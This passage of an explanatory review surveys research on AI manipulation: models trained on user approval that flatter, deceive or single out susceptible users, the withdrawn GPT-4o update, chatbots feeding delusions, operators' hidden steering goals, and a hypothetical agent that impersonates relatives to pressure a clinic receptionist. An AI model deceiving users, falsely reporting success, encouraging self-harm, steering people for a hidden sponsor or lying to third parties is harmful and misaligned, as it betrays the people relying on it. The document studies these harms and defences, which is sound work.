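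Judging a chatbot by a user's original preferences counts against it if it teaches him to enjoy opera, while judging it by his later preferences approves of any change that leaves him easy to please. Some researchers have instead used an estimate of "natural shifts", meaning how people's preferences would have changed without the system, as the basis for comparison. This allows for ordinary growth, but it requires guessing at changes that nobody observed, and it still treats the new love of opera as a deviation. It may be better to ask whether the person would have agreed to the change if he had known about it in advance. The opera lover might well have agreed, but the man with the history essays probably would not have, and a system in training cannot easily ask him.

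### Models that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the answers these users rated highly and away from those rated badly.

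There were four kinds of users. Some told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Some wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed. Some were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they tried it. The others asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

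Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of smoking and agreeing with extreme political views. The model replied only once in each therapy and political conversation, so training produced extreme sycophancy even with the shortest possible horizon. The smoking conversations had two steps, and the model got the user's later approval by influencing what the user did between them. This case is closer to the reading example, although the model changed a decision and not necessarily a lasting taste.

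Most real people would not thank a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users, who approved of good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the first version, the background information included hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. As in the café example, the model learns to give the answer that earns the most approval, but here that answer differs from person to person, so the model benefits from telling users apart.

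This makes the problem hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and the model that had learned to target 2 percent of users showed no difference. When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even where it planned to deceive them, and the reasoning rarely led it to abandon the harmful answer.

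The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to be exploitable, and the researchers concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. Their best response to these limitations is the 2 percent result, which requires only that a few real users reward bad answers. Larger models, up to a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often it happens in commercial products, which combine votes with other signals.

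### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI added user votes to the training signals for a GPT-4o update, which it released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

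OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. Its early assessment was that the votes and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody outside the company can say how much the votes contributed.

The café example shows how a small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.1 higher than the flattering one on quality but 0.2 lower on votes. If votes have weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer has the higher combined score only if 0.2w < 0.1(1 − w), or when w is less than one-third. A developer who raised the weight of votes from 30 to 35 percent would therefore make the flattering answer score higher.

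Several checks failed before the release. The model did well on OpenAI's behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training, and users' approval can't rule out sycophancy in a model that has learned to win approval by flattery.

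OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its training still produced a sycophantic model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". One can accept his point without believing that the model had goals in any strong sense.

### Other sources of sycophancy

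Flattery has causes other than user votes. Developers usually train a model first to predict ordinary text (pretraining), then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Researchers have mostly blamed preference training, because raters often prefer agreeable answers.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each training stage, using three tests. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

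In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result with one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It gave up the correct answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. In the most similar test by Yang and colleagues, the rate rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues applied more pressure, with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, so the model already gave in most of the time before preference training and had less room to get worse.

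In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, none of which came from users' votes, the "better" answer came from a large model and the "worse" one from a small model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that training favoured the small model's answers, OLMo gave in only 0.6 percent of the time. With the original labels, it had learned the large model's tendency to give in from answers that contained no visible examples of it.

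Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame for flattery than users' preferences. That seems fair for the models they tested, but none of them had learned from live user votes, as GPT-4o had. Evidence from Gemini, a large commercial model, also supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests, but it did not report a separate result for sycophancy. A developer who stopped training on votes would remove one cause of flattery but might leave much of it in place.

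### Effects on people who ask for advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, 51 percent of a model's responses told the writer they were not at fault.

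In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

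*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives a more reassuring picture. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. The chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, although 82 percent of the 249 experts surveyed predicted that it would push them further apart.

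The likely explanation is that the chatbot also gave people information and they partly corrected for its bias. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it improved accuracy. Sycophancy did harm in this experiment too, because a more sycophantic version cancelled the benefit of the advice and left choices about as far apart as with no chatbot.

The two experiments are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a more candid one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser. The subject probably matters as well, because a chatbot can give users information about investing that they may not have, but in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story and so less information to offset the flattery.

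Their findings also seem to conflict on what people like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although the second difference could be due to chance. Perhaps people prefer about as much flattery as current products provide. That would limit how much flattery training on approval produces, but it would not make models more candid.

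Neither experiment tested for lasting preference change, and direct evidence of it in people is thin. The closest evidence is the month-long companion study by Kirk and colleagues, in which some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. But the researchers set the AI's warmth themselves, and no system had learned to change people's preferences to earn approval later.

### Conversations with delusional users

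As with emotional pressure, averages may be a poor guide to how the people at greatest risk are affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm in connection with chatbots, most of them users of GPT-4o. Some believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or brought an AI to consciousness, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

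A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as very important, for instance by saying that an idea could become a multibillion-dollar business. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next few messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others.

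When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17 percent in one place and 33 percent in another.

These figures come from some of the worst cases and don't measure how common such cases are. The sycophancy category is broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners do too. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether flattery caused the delusions or whether people with delusions drew more flattery from the chatbot. Jared Moore, who led the study, was suitably careful when he told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least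 play a role in" delusional spirals.

If the user and the chatbot influence each other, they could form a feedback loop. The user proposes a grand idea, the chatbot praises it, and the user returns with a grander one. Each answer might win approval by itself, so the user could end up far from where they started even if the chatbot has no long-term plan.

### How recent models score

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero for sycophancy on 22 of 24 measurements with older kinds of test, which check for behavior such as giving in to a false claim. But one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user's feelings in 80 percent of its answers to ten requests for personal advice, compared with 30 percent for human advisers. Ten requests are too few for a precise figure, and validating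 feelings is not always a fault.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate sycophancy from ordinary kindness. A simulated user puts pressure on the model over five messages, and a judge scores whether the model sticks to the evidence and, separately, whether it responds properly to the user's feelings. Eight models available in September 2026 failed between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. Nearly all the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so these rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often people meet sycophancy in daily life.

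The researchers also changed the models' instructions. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that two of the models failed.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold or dismissive | GPT-6-Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra, cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9 | under 2 | 8.2 | under 2 |

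An instruction can thus greatly reduce sycophancy, whatever caused it. Asking only for accuracy also made the models colder, but a benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have shown just the improvement. The more balanced instructions avoided the coldness, though they may work less well elsewhere because the researchers wrote them with this test in mind.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from real conversations with users affected by delusions and had a range of models write the next reply. All the models produced less sycophantic and delusional content than the original chatbots, but some were less likely to discourage users from harming themselves or others. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6 percent of replies, compared with 86.2 percent in the originals. Some of this improvement comes from the selection of especially bad excerpts, since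 GPT-4o produced delusional content in only 50.3 percent of replies when the researchers ran it again. Models did worse in longer conversations, failing to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time when 350 earlier messages were added, up from 30.0 percent.

Sycophancy has not steadily declined. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant change since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini family rose between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to roughly its earlier level in 3.0.

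### Changing the reward or the time of the feedback

The most direct remedy for flattery is to give users' votes less weight, or none. In the café example, this works once other signals favour candour enough to outweigh the votes. Replacing users with paid raters is a more limited remedy. Raters can also prefer flattery, but as Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the individual rater. It can therefore learn to flatter people in general, but not to pick out the gullible 2 percent.

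Developers could also ask users for feedback once the consequences are known. If the man with the café rated the advice a year later, after the rent had ruined him, he would probably prefer the answer that had warned him. This should work well when an answer has clear and fairly quick results. It would work less well for someone whose chatbot told him he was right in a quarrel, because he may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship.

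By the time users give delayed feedback, the system may have changed their preferences. Someone who has been shown angry commentary for a month might give it top marks. Delayed ratings are therefore a remedy for flattery but not for preference change.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this is wise depends on how OpenAI measures that satisfaction. Asking people later what they think of an earlier answer would discourage flattery. But adding up their satisfaction over many conversations would lengthen the horizon, and a longer horizon is what made changing the man's taste worthwhile in the earlier example (1.3 against 1.2).

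### Shorter horizons and penalties

Shortening the horizon has the opposite strengths. It removes the incentive to sacrifice approval now in order to have a more easily satisfied user later, but does nothing about flattery that earns approval immediately. It also discourages some helpful behavior. A good tutor who sets hard exercises might earn 0.4 today and 0.9 once the pupil has come to enjoy mathematics, the same numbers as for angry commentary. A system that looks only one step ahead would avoid both the exercises and the commentary.

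It is also unclear how urgently language models need the remedy. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and did not find significantly more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect long horizons to become more dangerous as training methods improve. That is plausible, but the incentive to change preferences has better support in theory than in experiments on chatbots.

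A developer could keep the long horizon and penalize the system for changing a person's preferences. In the reading example, any penalty above 0.1 for changing the man's taste would make history the better choice again. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also describes hiding the incentive by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state. With either method, the developer has to decide which changes count and what baseline to measure them against, which again raises the problem of whose preferences to use. The penalty would also apply to the tutor, unless the developer made an exception for changes that people would welcome. It would not cover the flattery about the café, which can cost the man his savings without changing what he wants.

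### Where filtering and safety training fell short

A developer might keep training on user approval but remove the bad examples. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations before each round of training and discard the harmful ones. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked well everywhere. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

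The researchers also mixed ordinary safety training data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75 percent of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Filtering also has trouble with other kinds of training data. The Google DeepMind team reports that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, though it studied negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail rather than sycophancy. Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 by removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, using a method that had worked against other unwanted behaviour, but the effect was weak. Their explanation is that the tendency to give in was spread so thinly over the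 whole dataset that each pair looked harmless, so a filter that checks examples one at a time could not detect it.

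## Steering users for someone else's hidden benefit

An assistant in this category steers users toward a product or opinion that benefits an operator, an advertiser or a political sponsor, while appearing to work only for the users. The hidden beneficiary defines the category, whatever method the assistant uses. It can lie to users or guilt-trip them, but it may not need to. Somebody wants users steered this way, whereas a model that learns to flatter people for favorable ratings may do harm that nobody wanted.

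A woman whose boiler has broken asks a home-repair assistant which of two models to buy. The assistant tells her that model A is quieter, that model B is cheaper to repair and that either would suit her house. It adds that on balance it would choose A. Every sentence is accurate and polite, but A's maker pays the operator £80 for each sale, and the operator has told the assistant to favour A whenever the choice is close.

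### What the payment does to the advice

The woman wrongly believes that the assistant chose A for her sake, so the concealment is a kind of deception. But she has learned nothing false about boilers, and a fact-checker who looked up noise levels and repair costs would find nothing to correct.

Mistaking a paid recommendation for an independent one matters because people treat recommendations as evidence. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two boilers, A and B, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one for her. She also thinks an independent adviser would pick the better one 80 percent of the time. If an independent adviser recommends A, she should be 80 percent confident in it. If the assistant would have recommended A regardless, she learns nothing from its advice and should stay at 50 percent. If she knows only the probability c that A's maker bought the recommendation, her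 confidence should be (0.8 + 0.2c)/(1 + c), which is 60 percent when c is one-half.

A label on this recommendation is therefore more useful to her than a general notice that some recommendations are sponsored. But even a perfect label only brings her unjustified confidence back down to 50 percent, and she still has to find out which boiler is better.

An assistant on a boiler maker's own website, under the maker's name, would not belong in this category. A buyer would expect it to recommend the maker's boilers and would discount its advice, although it could still lie to her or frighten her. Partial disclosure is harder to judge. A shop's assistant is obviously there to sell her a boiler, but she may not guess that the shop earns twice as much on one model as on another. To be open with her, the shop would have to reveal the difference in commission, because that is the fact relevant to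 her choice.

An operator can limit the topics an assistant discusses without misleading users if the assistant discloses the limit. If a boiler maker's assistant says that it can help only with the maker's products, the restriction serves the maker, but a customer knows to look elsewhere for a comparison. The same restriction becomes hidden steering if the assistant calls one of those products "the best boiler for your house" without saying that it considered no others. Similarly, a political party can openly run a chatbot that argues for its policies, but a voting guide labelled neutral misleads people if the party pays for it, even if the guide quotes every manifesto correctly.

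### Hidden goals in experiments with people

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's hidden goals affect people's decisions. The 233 participants were given hypothetical problems about either money or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Harmful purchases included excessive products and ones that would make the buyer dependent, and harmful ways of coping included self-blame.

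Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. The first two rows of the table give percentages of decisions, and the other rows give percentages of participants.

| Outcome | Money: neutral | Money: hidden goal | Money: goal and tactics | Emotional: neutral | Emotional: hidden goal | Emotional: goal and tactics |
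|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Switched to the good option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5 | 86.8 | 78.9 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 75.6 |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in decisions about money, 35.8 percent with the neutral agent and 62.3 percent with the agent that had a hidden goal. The effect is large on either set of figures, and most people still found the agent that steered them helpful.

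Adding the tactics did not make people switch more often. This fits the DeepMind experiments on emotional pressure, in which telling the model to manipulate made little difference to its success on public policy. But the agent given only a hidden goal could still think of tactics itself, so the result doesn't show that honest argument would have worked as well. It does suggest that an operator can steer people without knowing any psychology, by putting a goal in the instructions. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

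### Honest arguments for a hidden preference

Sponsors often want something less drastic than a harmful choice, such as selling one good boiler instead of another. An experiment published in October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, comes closer to this. It examined whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, as they usually assume they do.

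In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what, to evaluate a farm advisory service. The specialists worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommended whether a fictional cooperative should expand the service or end it. They faced four technical decisions during the analysis, each with two defensible options, such as whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to large ones.

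*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the study, says that hidden instructions gave the agent its preferences. A coin flip determined which option it would favour in each decision, including the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know that it had any assigned preference. The instructions also told the agent to stay honest, falsify no data and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

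The analysts sided with the agent in 86 percent of the technical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86 minus 14). Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed.

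The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The 82 percent comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than the 86 percent, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the technical choices that lead to it, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

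When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may not have been fooling themselves, because a person can hear an argument, find it convincing and adopt it. But anyone who read their explanations to learn where the decisions came from would have missed the main influence.

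A coin flip set the agent's preferences, so nobody stood to gain from them. The experiment is useful here because the agent argued honestly and hid only its reason for favoring one side. Both options were defensible, so an analyst without a strong view lost little by taking the agent's, and the result does not show that the analysts were gullible. The agent was also useful in other ways. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 6 percent with AI and 55 percent without.

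The study's participants knew statistics but not farming, and Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been harder to sway. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but this is a small concern because the effect was so large.

A sponsor would gain most by influencing close decisions. A company that sold the advisory service would only need the agent to favor whichever technical options made the service look effective. The cooperative would receive a competent analysis, and a reviewer could not call any of the choices in it wrong.

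### Why tests of models and messages miss it

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for hidden interests in the models themselves. It adapts the idea of dark patterns, designs that lead people to do things they didn't intend, usually for someone's profit. The researchers sent 660 prompts, written to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, to 14 models released in 2024 or earlier. AI judges found the behaviour in 48 percent of the answers.

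The most relevant category is brand bias, in which a chatbot favours its developer's company or products. It appeared in 29 percent of answers on average, ranging from 1 percent for Mistral 7B to 64 percent for GPT-4. "Sneaking", in which the chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase, appeared in 79 percent. A sponsor might value sneaking too, since a summary of customer reviews could soften the complaints about boiler A.

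These rates apply to prompts designed to cause trouble, so they provide little evidence about ordinary conversations. The judges may also have been biased, as the one from Google's Gemini family was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini models. The paper describes some models as "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the models' answers can't establish that. A model may praise its developer because of its training data, and a chatbot that ranks its developer's model first may occasionally be right.

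Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions behind commercial chatbots. CogManip, a benchmark by Yue and colleagues, avoids this problem by supplying its own instructions. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, the assistant receives a goal that the user cannot see, then talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays the user. The judge scores 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

Four of the 13 models tested averaged above 30: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. A general ranking placed these four among the five most capable models. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower, which is some evidence that training can keep a capable model from manipulating people. Scores were relatively high in scenarios about consumer advice, life planning and civic questions.

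When given a hidden goal, the models seldom invented facts. Fabrication averaged below 1 point out of 10, while flattery, concealing the goal behind apparent agreement, and posing as neutral each averaged above 3. The assistant in the boiler example uses the strategies that hide the goal. Scores for these concealment strategies are probably inflated, because the judge reads the assistant's private reasoning, where an assistant with a secret instruction will naturally mention it.

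Yue and colleagues also had each conversation scored for how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement. Higher manipulation totals were strongly correlated with lower independence (−0.89 across 65 averages). Emotional blackmail had the strongest link, but concealing the goal had no significant link, and users seemed slightly more independent when the assistant posed as neutral. Perhaps hidden goals don't work on a simulated user, or perhaps a user who has been steered without noticing looks independent to a judge reading the transcript, as the analysts in Anthropic's experiment might have.

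*The Hidden Puppet Master* compared such judgements with what happened to real people. In the study, 1,035 adults in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for instance on whether to start investing. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, such as selling something, collecting data, spreading a viewpoint or making the user dependent. Each incentive had a benevolent counterpart, and some versions used personal details about the participant. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For investing, the belief was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

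The researchers also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, although some consistently overestimated or underestimated it. Their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, which account for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Such predictions might help a developer compare two versions of an assistant over thousands of conversations, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether the woman with the boiler had been steered.

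### Whether knowing about an influence weakens it

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested DISARM, an interface that exposes an AI agent's hidden steering during a conversation. In the study, 488 people sought advice from an agent that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the agent's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels then marked the suspect replies. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and described the hidden incentive it might serve.

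When an interface exposed the agent's tactics and incentives, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's goal, compared with 15.3 points without it, a 78 percent reduction. The agent could use 17 tactics, from flattery to false authority, and the benefit held after adjustment for differences between the eight topics. This casts some doubt on the idea that every mechanism needs its own remedy, since telling someone that an adviser has an agenda may protect them to some extent whichever tactics the adviser uses. The experiment can't confirm this, because the interface exposed the tactics and the incentives together.

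The agent was also manipulative with everyone, so no comparison group saw warnings about an honest agent. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether people resisted the manipulation or distrusted anything with a warning on it. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The warnings lowered trust in the agent's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered participants' intention to act on its advice by only 0.52.

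However, earlier research that the DISARM paper reviews found that disclosure does not reliably protect people from biased advice and can backfire. After a disclosure, some people gave the advice too much weight, and some felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The woman might feel, for example, that turning down a recommendation after hearing about the commission amounts to accusing the adviser of dishonesty. That pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot than with a human adviser.

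*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites research in which warning users that an AI was biased made them no better at avoiding its effects. Requarth describes a senior colleague who uses AI feedback on grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". Sabour and colleagues' results also suggest that suspicion alone does not protect users. Among people making financial decisions, more noticed signs of an ulterior motive when the agent used established tactics (28.9 against 13.2 percent), but about as many decisions went the agent's way. These are group averages, so the people who noticed may have been the ones who resisted.

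The findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of knowing about bias depends on how specific the knowledge is. Someone who knows only that AI can be biased does not know which sentence to doubt or in which direction to correct. DISARM's users learned that the particular agent they were using was pushing them, where it was doing so, and possibly why. Anthropic's experiment does not settle the question, because nobody told the analysts about the agent's preferences. Six of them guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that a coin toss was involved.

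The timing of a disclosure also seems to matter. At the end of the DISARM study, the researchers told all participants about the agent's hidden incentive. Participants then thought less of its advice whether or not they had seen warnings during the conversation, but those who had seen none still rated it higher. A sponsorship notice in the terms of service, or at the end of a long chat, would probably be less effective than one beside the recommendation.

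DISARM would be difficult to build into real products because its labels came from the agent's own plan, in which the agent had to commit to at most one tactic and one incentive before each reply. A dishonest operator would not provide such a plan. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (a score of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance). Even a perfect classifier of tactics would miss the boiler recommendation, because it contains no tactics.

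Users also need to know how to respond to a warning. In 40.5 percent of their messages, people using DISARM carried on without any resistance. They challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5 percent and asked for another perspective in 5.5 percent. The researchers worry that a protective interface could become a "honeypot" that reassures people enough to keep them talking to a system they would be better off leaving.

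### Loyalty and audits

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means putting the clients' interests ahead of their own. A similar duty for AI assistants would forbid the £80 from affecting the recommendation, whereas a disclosure rule only requires the operator to mention it. In the example, disclosure takes the woman down to 50 percent, but loyalty would give her the 80 percent she thought she had. The duty would make little sense for an assistant that openly represents a manufacturer, so it would have to be limited to assistants that present themselves as working for the user.

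A breach is hard to prove because A and B are both reasonable choices, so no single answer shows that the assistant was disloyal. An auditor could adapt Anthropic's experiment by asking the same question hundreds of times and randomly changing which maker pays. If the assistant favoured A far more often when A's maker was paying, the auditor would know that the money was influencing the advice, even if every answer looked sensible. The test would require access to a working copy of the assistant and its commercial settings, which an operator is unlikely to volunteer.

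Reading the operator's instructions is simpler, and it would have exposed the hidden goals in all of these experiments with people, because the researchers put them there. Instructions also strongly affect some models. Yue and colleagues found that both harmful and benign instructions considerably changed DeepSeek-V3.2's use of manipulative tactics, so an auditor who removed a bad instruction could expect the behaviour to improve.

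An audit of an assistant's instructions would miss a preference that comes from training. Kran and colleagues sent their prompts to the models without any operator's instructions and still found brand bias. The audit could also miss an operator who kept the instructions neutral but put a sponsor's products at the top of the list the assistant searches. Auditors would have to test what the assistant recommends as well as read its instructions.

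In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that deception by chatbots is often embedded in ordinary helpfulness, so no single exchange stands out. They therefore want auditors to follow interactions over time instead of examining snapshots. They offer no experiment, but their argument applies well to a sponsor who wants a small advantage in each of many conversations.

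Developers could also change how assistants give advice on close decisions. 凤凰网 reports that the Anthropic researchers suggest having agents present the strongest case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, because many analysts abandoned a position they had already taken. Presenting both sides would at least have shown them that the other option was defensible. It would help the woman less, because she already has a fair account of both boilers and is relying on the assistant to choose between them.

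## Pressure by AI agents on people who are not their users

AI agents often need the cooperation of people who never asked for their help. Suppose a man asks an agent to get his mother an earlier appointment at a busy clinic, and the receptionist replies that the list is full. The agent sends her two more messages, posing first as the man's sister and then as a neighbour, and both times falsely says that the mother is getting worse. The receptionist moves the mother up the list, so another patient has to wait longer. The man never sees the messages and is happy with the agent.

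This category covers people who, like the receptionist, are outside the conversation between an agent and its user, and whom the agent manipulates because it needs their cooperation to finish a task. The agent can use any of the methods described so far. Here it deceives the receptionist and plays on her sympathy.

A user has chosen to deal with an AI, usually knows that it is one, and can stop using it. The receptionist did not choose to deal with one and believes that she has heard from three worried people. She also gives the system no feedback to learn from, and users' ratings contain almost no information about how it treats her. The ratings contain some information about how it treats users, but they are an unreliable guide to users' interests because users may rate flattery highly even when it does not serve them.

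People who use AI to run scams also target strangers, but they choose to deceive them. The man only wanted an appointment, and the agent came up with the deception.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an agent put similar pressure on a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The models are not available to the public in this configuration.

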